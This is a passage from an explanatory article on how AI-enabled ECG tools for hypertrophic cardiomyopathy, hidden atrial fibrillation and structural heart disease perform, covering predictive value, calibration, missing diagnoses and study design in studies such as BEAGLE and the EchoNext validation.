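Viz HCM finds some forms of the disease much more easily than others. At the University of Virginia, Lewontin and colleagues found that the wall between the ventricles was thicker in patients it flagged than in patients it missed. Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram*, tested it at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center on 150 patients with HCM confirmed by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). It flagged 58% of them overall, including 24 of 29 (83%) whose thickening was mainly at the tip of the heart but only 59 of 114 (52%)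 whose thickening was mainly in the wall between the ventricles.

The Mayo model's results varied even more between hospitals. At one fixed threshold, its sensitivity was 62.1% in Bern, 73.7% in Oxford and 93.1% in Seoul. In Seoul, 36% of the patients had thickening at the tip of the heart, compared with 6% in Bern. If the model had flagged this form and other forms as often as Viz HCM did in Los Angeles, the different mix of patients would account for about nine points of the 31-point gap between Bern and Seoul. Bern's patients were also older and had more of other heart diseases, and each hospital used a different make of ECG machine.

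The more serious concern for screening is that every HCM patient in the FDA's test already had a diagnosis, perhaps because of symptoms or an obviously abnormal ECG. People with undiagnosed HCM may have milder disease and more normal-looking ECGs. Siontis and colleagues found that the Mayo model flagged 86% of HCM patients with an abnormal ECG and 60% of those with a normal one. If Viz HCM's sensitivity in undiagnosed people were half the published figure, its PPV at 0.2% prevalence would be about 7%.

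The false-alarm rate is also an average, over healthy people and people with conditions that resemble HCM. Suppose a tool flags 0.5% of healthy people and 10% of people with a look-alike condition. If 4% of people without HCM have such a condition, the false-alarm rate is 0.88%, close to the rate in the FDA's test. In a heart clinic where 20% of people without HCM have one, the rate is 2.4%. At an HCM prevalence of 0.2%, this difference would lower the PPV from about 13% to 5% with no change in the tool.

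To test Viz HCM, Park and colleagues chose 83 comparison patients whose MRI scans showed no heart muscle disease. The device flagged none of them, so its specificity and PPV in the study were both 100%. The researchers, three of whom work for Viz.ai, acknowledge that they did not test it on conditions that resemble HCM and that the true specificity might be lower. Eighty-three people are also too few to estimate specificity precisely. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 95.6%, and at that specificity the PPV would be under 3% in a population where 0.2% of people have the disease.

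At Virginia, the comparison patients were people whom doctors had referred for possible HCM and who turned out not to have it. The device flagged eight of 174, or 4.6%, more than five times the rate in the FDA's test. Most of the eight had another condition that affects the heart muscle, such as thickening caused by high blood pressure. Two had relatives with HCM and some thickening of their own, short of the diagnostic limit, so the device may have picked up early disease. (The team analysed 3,499 ECGs from its 404 patients, and repeated recordings may also have affected the count.)

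Lewontin and colleagues report a PPV of 94%, but more than half their patients had HCM. Combining Virginia's accuracy with a prevalence of 0.2% in Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 3%. That figure is no better a guide to the general population than 94%, because far fewer people there resemble HCM patients. To predict the PPV at a new clinic, researchers need to know the prevalence of HCM there and which conditions the patients without HCM have.

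### What happened when hospitals switched it on

Cleveland Clinic began using Viz HCM in routine care in February 2024. Desai, Jadam and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiographic Analysis to Diagnose Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, followed the first eight and a half months. The device analysed ECGs from 45,873 adults and flagged 1,265 of them:

- 511 already had a diagnosis of HCM.
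- 63 received a new diagnosis after the flag.
- 691 did not have HCM.

Of the flagged patients, 574 had the disease, a PPV of 45%. But 511 of those 574 had already been diagnosed, so flagging them was of little use. Excluding them leaves 754 flagged patients and 63 new diagnoses, a PPV of 8%, or one new diagnosis for every 12 flags.

The 45% is much higher than the FDA's projection partly because Cleveland Clinic runs a specialist HCM centre. Flagged patients already known to have HCM made up 1.1% of everyone tested, more than five times the prevalence the FDA assumed. The 8% is lower than the projection, probably in part because the device flagged people with conditions that resemble HCM. It wrongly flagged 691 people, compared with about 390 expected at the false-alarm rate in the FDA's test. Cleveland Clinic lists a narrowed aortic valve and high blood pressure among the actual diagnoses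 of those wrongly flagged.

Cleveland Clinic also reports a sensitivity of 100% at the lowest threshold, "based on the study design". The researchers looked for new cases of HCM only among the patients the device flagged, who had scores of at least 0.85. Patients with undiagnosed HCM and lower scores were not scanned or counted as cases. The study therefore recorded no false negatives, and the calculated sensitivity would be 100% however many cases the device missed. The device found 574 cases, so if its true sensitivity was 68.4%, as in the FDA's test, it would have missed about 265 more.

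The published abstract gives 95% instead of 100%. That is still far above the 58% to 68% in the three studies that started with known patients and counted how many the device flagged, and it has the same blind spot for people without a diagnosis. The sensitivities at higher thresholds are also relative to the cases found at the lowest one. The PPVs do not have this problem:

| Score needed for a flag | Share of the known cases flagged | Specificity | PPV |
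|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 99.6% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 99.1% | 55% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 98.4% | 45% |

Philanthropic donations paid for the study, and Desai is a consultant to Viz.ai.

A study at five other US health systems excluded patients who already had a diagnosis, which makes it closer to the device's intended use. EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that the device screened nearly 146,000 ECGs during 2023 and flagged about 3%, or roughly 4,400. Clinicians reviewed just under 70% of the flags. The researchers enrolled 217 patients for follow-up, and 17 of them were diagnosed with HCM.

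Lin and colleagues report this result as a PPV of 7.8% (17 of 217). This is close to Cleveland's 8%, but the denominator includes only the patients who enrolled, a small and selected part of those flagged. The PPV among all flagged patients could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how many of the others had HCM.

During the study, the researchers adjusted the threshold, which almost halved the share of ECGs flagged. Reviewed flags led to enrolment about as often as before. The change greatly reduced the work of reviewing flags, but the enrolment rate does not measure how many patients with HCM were no longer flagged as a result.

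### Turning a score into a probability

The device's score runs from 0 to 1, but it is not a calibrated probability of HCM. If it were, at least 95% of the Cleveland patients with scores of 0.95 or more would have had the disease, but only 66% did.

Prevalence is one reason why a score can be wrong in this way, and a formula can correct for it. Suppose a model gives well-calibrated probabilities in a group with prevalence π, and a hospital wants to use it where the prevalence is π′. A predicted probability *p* then becomes

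*p*′ = *p*(π′/π) / [*p*(π′/π) + (1 − *p*)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

This is Bayes' rule again. It removes the old prevalence from the prediction and puts in the new one. In terms of odds, it multiplies every patient's odds by the same number:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

If a model were calibrated to the FDA's test group, where the prevalence was 9.1%, a predicted probability of 90% would fall to 15% when adjusted for a population with a prevalence of 0.2%. Like the calculation of PPV, this adjustment assumes that only the prevalence has changed, so it cannot correct for milder disease or more look-alike conditions.

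Hospitals can avoid that assumption by recalibrating the model on their own patients. In the common method, they fit a logistic regression to patients whose diagnosis they know:

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)],

where *q* is the new probability and the data determine *a* and *b*. A pure change of prevalence corresponds to *b* = 1, with only *a* moving. If the original scores were too extreme, *b* comes out below 1 and pulls them towards the middle.

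*Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients*, from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, describes how researchers converted Viz HCM's scores into probabilities of disease. They ran the device on nearly 71,000 patients, and it flagged 1,522. Cardiologists reviewed the flagged patients' records and scans to establish who had HCM, and the team used logistic regression to calibrate the scores. A doctor could then tell a patient "You have about a 60 percent chance of having HCM" instead of reporting only a flag. The team also estimated the positive predictive value (PPV) at different cutoffs of the new score, but the hospital's account doesn't give the values. It says only that the PPV of the original flags "may" be low.

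The team reports that the new probabilities agreed well with the observed frequency of disease. Some agreement is automatic, because a logistic regression of this kind always matches the overall frequency in the patients used to fit it. Agreement in later patients or at another hospital would be stronger evidence, and the researchers say that the method's use elsewhere remains to be demonstrated. Viz.ai sponsored the study, and its corresponding author is a paid consultant to the company. The probabilities apply only to flagged patients, since the cardiologists did not review the rest.

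Mount Sinai's researchers suggest sorting flagged patients by probability so that doctors review the most likely cases first, but they warn against using the score to exclude low-scoring patients from review. The Cleveland figures imply that about 430 of the flagged patients there scored between 0.85 and 0.90, and that roughly a quarter of them had HCM. A hospital that stopped reviewing this group would do a third less review work but miss about 114 of the 574 cases. A patient who ranks low among those flagged may still be far more likely to have HCM than someone the device did not flag.

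### Whether a low PPV is acceptable

The FDA knew that most flags would be wrong when it allowed the device onto the market. It reasoned that HCM is hard to diagnose, that follow-up tests carry little risk, and that finding the disease in people without symptoms is worth the false alarms. The decision also set the conditions for later devices of this type.

The number of echocardiograms needed to find one case, 1/PPV, supports this argument. It is about seven at the FDA's projected PPV and 12 at the rate Cleveland Clinic saw in patients without a known diagnosis, compared with 500 if people were scanned at random at a prevalence of 0.2%. An echocardiogram is also harmless in itself, and a doctor can dismiss some flags without one by checking the patient's records, as with the 511 patients whose diagnosis Cleveland Clinic already knew.

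Hospitals would not otherwise have scanned people at random, so in practice the flags add work. The FDA's figures imply about 10 flags per 1,000 people. Mount Sinai's rate was about 21 and Cleveland's about 28, so a hospital that planned its staffing from the FDA's figures could face two or three times the work it expected. Clinicians at the five health systems left about 30% of the flags unreviewed. The work may also continue after an echocardiogram. Park and colleagues warn that, across a large population, even a small increase in false alarms could overwhelm clinics and lead to unnecessary MRI scans and specialist visits. A drop of half a percentage point in specificity would add about 500 false alarms per 100,000 people.

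The FDA's evidence on how doctors would respond to a flag came from a usability test with 16 cardiologists. The agency considered this adequate because doctors in other specialties would probably be more inclined to refer patients for follow-up, which is the device's purpose. That reduces the risk that they ignore a correct flag, but it also means more patients are tested because of a false one.

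The device missed 92 of the 291 patients with HCM. The FDA calls missed cases the primary risk and argues that the device's high specificity addresses it, but specificity measures false alarms, not missed cases. The relevant safeguard is the label's warning that doctors must not use the device to rule HCM out.

The value of an early flag depends on what doctors can do with the extra time. At Virginia, 53 of the 155 patients the device correctly identified had an ECG that it would have flagged before their diagnosis, in one case 16 years before. In Los Angeles, nine patients had such an ECG, a median of 2.6 years before the MRI. Both studies looked back at people who eventually received a diagnosis, so they do not show how many early flags would never have led to one. People found by screening before they have symptoms may also benefit less from treatment than the patients doctors usually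 see. Park and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to establish whether such tools improve patients' long-term health.

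## Hidden atrial fibrillation: when the records do not contain the answer

A scan can show a thickened heart muscle on any day, but atrial fibrillation is harder to rule out because it comes and goes. A patient whose records never mention it may still have had undetected episodes. Researchers who test a model on such records cannot be sure which patients are free of the disease.

### A rhythm that comes and goes

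In atrial fibrillation, disorganised electrical impulses make the atria quiver instead of contracting. Blood can then pool and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Early episodes often stop on their own after minutes or hours, and many people feel nothing.

In the American College of Cardiology's *GUARD-AF* (2024), people aged 70 or over wore a recording patch for 14 days. Those with atrial fibrillation spent a median of 0.48% of the time in it, and their longest episodes lasted less than 40 minutes. A ten-second ECG at a random moment would have about a 1 in 200 chance of catching the abnormal rhythm in a person with that median figure.

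An ECG recorded in sinus rhythm, between episodes of atrial fibrillation, may still show signs of the condition. Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, explain that scarring slows the impulse as it crosses the atria, which can make the P wave slightly longer and more fragmented. Researchers in Belgium tested a Mayo Clinic model for detecting atrial fibrillation from such ECGs and found that the last part of the P wave, which comes from the left atrium, influenced its output most.

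Age is another clue, because networks can estimate it from an ECG and atrial fibrillation becomes more common as people get older. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* (Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues, 2026) warns that age may account for much of what these models predict.

### How the Mayo study labelled its patients

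Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, trained the Mayo network on sinus-rhythm ECGs from 126,526 patients. They tuned it on 18,116 others and tested it on a further 36,280. They labelled patients as follows:

- **Positive:** at least one Mayo ECG showed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter.
- **Negative:** no Mayo ECG showed either rhythm, and the patient's diagnosis codes did not mention atrial fibrillation.
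- **Excluded:** the codes mentioned atrial fibrillation, but no Mayo ECG showed it.

For each positive patient, the team tested the model on the first sinus-rhythm ECG in a window that began 31 days before the first ECG showing atrial fibrillation. For each negative patient, they used the first sinus-rhythm ECG on file.

The AUROC was 0.87, the sensitivity 79.0% and the specificity 79.5%. The test group had 3,051 positive and 33,229 negative patients, which works out to about 2,410 correct flags and 6,810 apparent false alarms, a PPV of 26%. Using each patient's highest score from all their ECGs in the first month of the window raised the AUROC to 0.90.

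The labelling rules probably made the task easier than screening would be. Across the whole study, the team excluded 11,880 patients who had only a diagnosis code and labelled 15,419 positive. Some of the excluded patients may have had episodes too brief for an ordinary ECG to catch, the kind that screening is meant to find. The team also excluded 5,325 patients with atrial fibrillation whose only sinus-rhythm ECGs came from before the 31-day window.

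The timing of the ECGs also improved the results. At least half of the positive patients' test ECGs came from the day of their first recorded episode or later, so doctors already had evidence of the disease in many of these patients. When the team used only ECGs taken after that episode, the AUROC was 0.90. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, also found that performance was especially high when they included ECGs from after the first recorded episode. An episode may temporarily change the atria, and some patients start taking drugs that alter the ECG. People with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation would not show these drug effects.

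### Why "no recorded atrial fibrillation" is a weak label

The positive label is fairly reliable, because trained staff under a cardiologist's supervision checked the rhythm on each ECG. The negative label means only that nobody at Mayo had recorded atrial fibrillation. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that some patients with this label probably had undetected atrial fibrillation, and that some apparent false alarms may have been correct.

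Trials show that heart monitoring finds atrial fibrillation that usual care misses. In *Risk-based screening for the evaluation of atrial fibrillation in general practice (R-BEAT)*, researchers lent a recorder for a week to adults with a moderate risk of atrial fibrillation. They found episodes of at least two minutes in 6.6% of participants, compared with 1% in a control period of usual care. NEJM Clinician reports a smaller difference in GUARD-AF, which randomly assigned nearly 12,000 people to a 14-day patch or usual care. Over about 15 months, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 5.0% of the patch group and 3.3% of the usual-care group.

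Patients with heart disease also have more ECGs than healthy patients, and each ECG is another chance to catch an episode. The Mayo study's rules added to this imbalance by requiring at least two ECGs for a positive patient, one in each rhythm, but only one for a negative patient.

### How missing diagnoses distort accuracy

Let *h* be the share of patients labelled negative who have hidden atrial fibrillation. Let *s* be the share of those hidden cases that the model flags, and *c* its true specificity. The specificity that researchers calculate from the records is then

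apparent specificity = (1 − *h*)*c* + *h*(1 − *s*).

The apparent sensitivity covers only the recorded cases. To see the effect, suppose that 5% of the negative patients in the Mayo test, about 1,660 people, had hidden atrial fibrillation. The true results depend on how many of them the model flagged:

| Assumption | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are complete | 79% | 79.5% | 26% |
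| 5% hidden, and the model flags 79% of them | 79% | 82.6% | 40% |
| 5% hidden, and the model flags 40% of them | 65% | 80.5% | 33% |
| 5% hidden, and the model flags 20.5% of them | 58% | 79.5% | 30% |

In the second row, hidden cases resemble recorded ones, and the missing diagnoses made the model look worse than it was. In the last row, the model flags hidden cases no more often than it flags healthy people, so its sensitivity for all atrial fibrillation is 21 percentage points lower than the study reported. The records can't show which row is closest to the truth.

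Unequal monitoring can make a useless model look useful. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, half have some other heart disease, and doctors monitor them more closely. Atrial fibrillation affects 500 people in each half, but doctors find and record 80% of the cases (400) in the closely monitored half and only 20% (100) in the other.

Suppose a model detects the other heart disease and flags everyone who has it. It flags 400 of the 500 recorded cases, an apparent sensitivity of 80%. It leaves 4,900 of the 9,500 patients labelled negative unflagged, an apparent specificity of 52%. In truth, it flags 500 of the 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation and 4,500 of the 9,000 without it, which is no better than chance. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal the problem if doctors there also monitored their sicker patients more closely.

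### Detecting hidden disease and predicting new disease

The Mayo model performed as well in the Belgian test, where the task was similar, as it had at Mayo. Mrak and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for both. The model did much less well, with a c-statistic of about 0.69, when researchers used it in a population study to predict which people with no known atrial fibrillation would develop the disease over the following years.

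The c-statistic extends the AUROC to events that happen at different times. If *S* is a person's score and *T* the time until diagnosis, then

C = P(*S*ᵢ > *S*ⱼ ∣ *T*ᵢ < *T*ⱼ).

In pairs of people where researchers knew who was diagnosed first, the model gave that person the higher score about 69% of the time. CHARGE-AF, a risk score based on age, blood pressure, weight and similar information, did equally well. Combining the two raised the figure to 72%.

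Detection means identifying patients who already have the disease at the time of the ECG, while prediction means identifying patients who don't have it yet but will develop it later. Someone who develops it in ten years may have healthy atria today, so a lower score for prediction does not mean that the model has become worse at detection. The 0.87 is also weak evidence of how well the model predicts.

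Detecting hidden atrial fibrillation and predicting new cases overlap in practice. Pantelidis and colleagues point out that only continuous monitoring from the day of the ECG could rule out earlier silent episodes. Some cases counted as new in a prediction study will be old ones that doctors have just noticed. Results also depend on how far ahead the model predicts. Another model, trained by Raghunath's team on patients without known atrial fibrillation, had an AUROC of 0.85 for a diagnosis within one year.

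Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 may also come from who was tested. When patients' ages vary widely, a model ranks many pairs correctly just by scoring older people higher. One model in the review had an AUROC of 0.88 in an ordinary group of patients but 0.76 when researchers matched patients by age and sex. Another scored 0.80 in people of varied ages and 0.62 in older people of similar ages.

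*Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* reports a prediction test that avoided unequal monitoring. More than 1,500 participants in a US study wore a monitor for 14 days, an average of six years after their ECG. A model estimated how well each participant's left atrium worked, and the researchers classed the fifth with the worst estimates as high risk. This group included half of the 82 participants with atrial fibrillation, and 14% of the group had the condition.

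### BEAGLE: monitoring people with high and low scores

The most direct remedy for missing diagnoses is to monitor people whether or not the model flags them. Mayo researchers did this in a prospective study called BEAGLE. Yao, Attia and colleagues (2021), in *Batch enrollment for an artificial intelligence-guided intervention to lower neurologic events*, describe a trial without clinic visits, and Mayo Clinic's *Batch Enrollment for AI-Guided Intervention to Lower Neurologic Events in Unrecognized AF* gives the entry criteria. The process had four main steps:

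1. The researchers searched health records, including doctors' free-text notes, for adults who had had an ECG in routine care and had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter. Patients also needed enough risk factors for stroke to qualify for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, if monitoring found the disease.
2. They excluded people who already took anticoagulants, had a history of bleeding in the skull, had end-stage kidney disease or carried an implanted heart device.
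3. They used the model's scores on stored ECGs to form a high-risk group, and sought low-risk patients who resembled that group in other ways.
4. They sent invitations in batches by letter or through the hospital's online portal. People who agreed gave consent on a website and received a monitor by post, to wear for up to 30 days.

Pantelidis and colleagues report that the researchers scored more than 669,000 patients. The 1,003 who completed the study came from 40 US states and had a mean age of 74. They wore the monitor for an average of 22.3 days. *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022) gives the main results:

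| | High predicted risk | Low predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 633 | 370 |
| Atrial fibrillation found by the monitor | 48 (7.6%) | 6 (1.6%) |
| Diagnosed over about ten months, with monitoring | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Diagnosed over about ten months, in usual care | 3.6% | 0.9% |

The odds of finding atrial fibrillation were about five times as high in the high-risk group. The 95% interval is wide (2.1 to 11.8), mainly because the low-risk group had only six cases. The researchers found one case for every 13 high-risk people they monitored, compared with one for every 62 low-risk people.

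This study provides much better evidence than the 2019 test did that the model can find undiagnosed disease. No participant had a known diagnosis, and both groups wore the same monitor, so differences in how often doctors had looked for the disease cannot explain the result. The study also suggests that a flag leads to a new diagnosis less often than the 2019 test might imply. In that test, 26% of flagged patients had atrial fibrillation, but many of those cases were already on record.

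The monitor found 54 cases, 48 of them (89%) in the high-risk group. Using 89% as the sensitivity would be misleading because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and 63% of participants were high risk. *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation* reports a screening study in Shimizu, Japan, in which an AI tool rated only 18% of residents as high risk. If 20% of eligible Mayo patients had high scores and the detection rate in each group stayed the same, the high-risk group would contain only 54% of the cases.

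Three weeks of monitoring still misses people with rare episodes. If episodes occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* a day, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(−*λt*). Monitoring for 22.3 days would therefore miss the disease about 4% of the time in someone who averages one episode a week, and 69% of the time in someone who averages one every 60 days.

### The comparison with usual care

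To estimate what would have happened without the study, the researchers matched each participant with an eligible person who had not enrolled. They paired people with similar propensity scores, which estimate from recorded characteristics how likely each person was to take part. In the high-risk group, participants were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation at 2.85 times the rate of their matches (95% interval 1.83 to 4.42), according to Healio's *AI-guided, targeted screening can detect undiagnosed AF in high-risk adults*.

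This near-tripling reflects the monitoring rather than the AI, because it compares people who wore a monitor with people who did not. R-BEAT found a larger relative increase without any AI. In BEAGLE, monitoring also multiplied diagnoses by a similar factor in both groups, 2.9 at high risk and 2.7 at low risk, although the increase in the low-risk group could be due to chance. The AI helped by identifying people in whom the same amount of monitoring finds more atrial fibrillation. Monitoring added 7.0 diagnoses per 100 people in the high-risk group, compared with 1.5 in the low-risk group.

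Matching can only balance what the records contain. A person who has noticed an occasional flutter in the chest may be more willing to accept a heart monitor and more likely to have atrial fibrillation, even if no doctor has recorded the symptom. That would exaggerate the benefit of screening. Volunteers may also be healthier than people who ignore the invitation, which would understate the benefit. Random assignment would have balanced these differences on average.

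The detection rates apply to people willing and able to take part. Participants had to respond to a letter or portal message, consent online and wear a device for weeks. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Batch Enrollment for AI-Guided Intervention to Lower Neurologic Events in Unrecognized AF* lists 1,225 people enrolled, so about 18% of them are not among the 1,003 who completed the study. A clinic that offered monitoring to every flagged patient might find a different rate, and would find no cases among those who declined.

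Mayo has since begun a randomised trial called REGAL. Its registry entry, *Realtime Diagnosis From Electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence-Guided Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, describes 2,000 planned participants in an Apple Watch group and a usual-care group, with completion expected in September 2026. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry of the same title specifies that participants must have a high AI score. The trial can therefore measure what long-term monitoring adds for such people, but it cannot test whether the model chose them better than age or CHARGE-AF would have. BEAGLE did not address whether finding atrial fibrillation by screening prevents strokes.

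### The 2026 validation of Tempus ECG-AF

Tempus ECG-AF, a commercial tool, predicts whether a patient will receive a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter within a year. Pfeifer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Center Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Model*, tested it on stored ECGs from 4,017 patients at three clinical sites. All were at least 65 and had no earlier atrial fibrillation, pacemaker or defibrillator. Reviewers read the patients' charts to confirm this and to establish what happened over the next year:

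| | Diagnosed within a year | Not diagnosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 74 | 317 | 391 |
| **Not flagged** | 166 | 3,460 | 3,626 |
| **Total** | 240 | 3,777 | 4,017 |

The sensitivity was 31% (95% interval 25% to 37%) and the specificity 92%. Among flagged patients, 19% were diagnosed (the positive predictive value), about four times the 4.6% rate among unflagged patients. The tool can help a clinic choose whom to monitor first, but it missed 166 of the 240 cases, so the absence of a flag provides little reassurance.

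The researchers set minimums in advance of 20% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. Both are easy to meet. At the study's 6% rate of diagnosis, a tool that only just met both would have a PPV of 8%, slightly more than the 6% expected from choosing patients at random. The actual results were considerably better than these minimums.

The study addresses several weaknesses of the 2019 Mayo test. It used outside sites, and its chart review removed patients with known atrial fibrillation more reliably than diagnosis codes alone would have. It also set one clear task, predicting atrial fibrillation over a year, and required a full year of follow-up before counting anyone as free of the disease.

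Some diagnoses may still be missing, because a year without a recorded episode depends on how often doctors checked, and careful chart review cannot recover an episode that nobody recorded. The possible effect can be estimated roughly from BEAGLE's detection rates. If monitoring had found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of the 317 apparent false alarms and 1.6% of the 3,460 unflagged patients without a diagnosis, there would have been about 80 more cases. The PPV would have risen from 19% to 25%, while sensitivity would have stayed at about 31%. Those rates come from a different model and different patients, so establishing the real figures for Tempus ECG-AF would require monitoring both flagged and unflagged patients.

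## EchoNext: learning from patients whom doctors had already sent for a scan

Medical records can miss atrial fibrillation because it comes and goes. They also miss a leaking valve, which is always present, if no doctor orders an echocardiogram. Developers of tools for structural heart disease (faults in the heart's muscle, valves or chambers) can therefore label only the patients who had that scan. But EchoNext, a tool from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, is meant mainly for patients who never had one.

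### One flag for many diseases

Poterucha and colleagues published the main study of EchoNext in *Nature* in July 2025. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, they used more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients over 14 years. The network takes the ECG tracing and seven routine values: age, sex, two heart rates and three intervals between parts of the beat. Patients contributed more than five pairs each on average, so for a fair internal test the team needed to keep all of a patient's pairs in either the training data or the test data. Tests at outside hospitals do not depend on this split.

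EchoNext has a composite target, which means that a patient counts as having the disease if the echocardiogram shows any item on a list. A 2026 review, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart*, gives the list:

- an ejection fraction of 45% or lower
- a left ventricular wall at least 1.3 cm thick
- moderate or severe weakness of the right ventricle
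- high pressure in the arteries of the lungs (pulmonary hypertension)
- moderate or severe valve disease
- a moderate or large amount of fluid around the heart.

The AUROC for this composite was 0.852 in the developers' own health system. In the conference abstract *Implementation of a Deep Learning Model Using Electrocardiogram Tracings to Address Disparities*, Daniels calls performance at three outside health systems "consistent" with that. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) give the published external range as 0.78 to 0.80, which is noticeably lower.

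In June 2026 the FDA cleared EchoNext for sale by Pathwai, whose chief executive, Pierre Elias, led the *Nature* study. The company's summary describes a test on one ECG from each of 102,219 consecutive patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada. Sensitivity for the composite was 73.7% and specificity was 75.2%. The summary calls this study "retrospective" on one page and "prospectively enrolled" on the next. All the patients had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other in ordinary care, which fits "retrospective" better.

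### What a composite target can hide

There are good reasons to combine diseases. The same scan confirms all of them, so a doctor who receives the flag takes the same next step whichever disease is behind it. The combined target is also more common than any single disease, which raises the PPV. The FDA's summary gives results for the composite and for six more specific flags:

| Flag | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
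|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 61.6% |
| Weak left ventricle | 11.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 34.8% |
| Weak right ventricle | 3.0% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 12.1% |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 8.9% | 64.1% | 81.1% | 25.3% |
| Leaking valve | 16.4% | 58.2% | 83.9% | 42.2% |
| Aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve) | 4.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| Severe thickening of the left ventricle | 5.9% | 48.2% | 81.3% | 14.2% |

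Sensitivity for the composite depends mostly on the common diseases. About 13% of patients with structural disease had aortic stenosis (4.5 of every 34.8). A tool that missed all of them but flagged everyone else with structural disease would have a composite sensitivity of 87%, well above EchoNext's. A hospital could not tell from that figure that the tool missed aortic stenosis, which surgeons can treat by replacing the valve.

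EchoNext does much better than that hypothetical tool, although its specific flag for aortic stenosis misses 45% of cases. Some of the patients it misses probably still get the general flag for structural disease, and would then have a scan that reveals the narrowed valve. The share of patients with aortic stenosis who get the general flag is therefore more useful for judging screening, but the summary does not include it.

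A composite result can also understate how much performance on a single disease drops at a new hospital. Otabor and colleagues, who were not involved in developing EchoNext, tested EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version, on 45,878 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The composite AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' own test data, while the AUROC for aortic stenosis fell from 0.859 to 0.783. Across the separate components, the AUROC in Boston ranged from 0.837 for a weak right ventricle down to 0.679 for a thickened heart wall, which was the most common component and was present in nearly half of the patients with structural disease.

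The score therefore depends on how the composite is defined. Otabor and colleagues found that EchoNext-Mini detected severe thickening better than mild thickening, and the cleared device counts only severe cases. rECHOmmend, an earlier tool with a similar purpose, had an AUROC of 0.91, but this is not comparable with either because its composite required a wall thicker than 1.5 cm and used a different cutoff for ejection fraction.

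Calibration differed even more between structural disease as a whole and the individual diseases. In Boston, the average predicted probability of structural disease was 44%, close to the true prevalence of 47%. For aortic stenosis, the average prediction was 40%, but the true prevalence was 5%. The developers' test data showed the same pattern, so the move to a new hospital did not cause it. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected the problem with the prevalence adjustment that also applies to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy scores, treating the released model as if half its training patients had had each disease. At a prevalence of 5%, this adjustment turns a predicted 40% into 3.4%.

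### Thirteen cardiologists and a tracing

The *Nature* study also compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* (2025) reports that on 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext was 77% accurate and the cardiologists were 64% accurate. The hospital's longer account gives the figure as 3,200 readings, half made unaided and half with help from the AI, which raised the cardiologists' accuracy to 69%.

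The result is good evidence that an ECG contains signs of structural disease that trained readers do not see. It is weak evidence about practice, because cardiologists diagnose a leaking valve from other information. They listen for a murmur, ask about breathlessness, look up earlier results and order an echocardiogram if they are in doubt. A hospital needs to know whether the tool would find patients whom doctors, with all of that information, fail to send for a scan, and a reading test does not measure this. Accuracy also counts a missed disease and an unnecessary scan as equal errors.

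The 69% is more relevant to a clinic, where a doctor will see the flag and decide what to do. If the two halves of the test were equally hard, cardiologists who copied EchoNext's answers would have scored about 77%, so the actual cardiologists must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The exercise did not affect any patient's care, so it does not predict how often doctors would ignore a flag in practice.

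### People whom nobody scanned

Selective verification occurs when only some of the people a tool is meant for receive the reference test, and those who receive it differ from the rest. Doctors order echocardiograms for patients with symptoms, murmurs or an abnormal ECG. People with disease but none of these signs are less likely to have a scan, and their ECGs may also be harder for the tool to tell from healthy ones.

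An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 300 people in a region have structural heart disease, and doctors have sent 200 of them for a scan:

| People with disease (invented) | Number | Flagged by the tool | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a scan | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Had no scan | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone | 300 | 240 | 80% |

Researchers who use the hospital's records see only the first row and report a sensitivity of 90%. The true figure is 80%, and it is 60% in the people for whom the tool could make the most difference. In general,

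true sensitivity = *v* × *s*₁ + (1 − *v*) × *s*₀,

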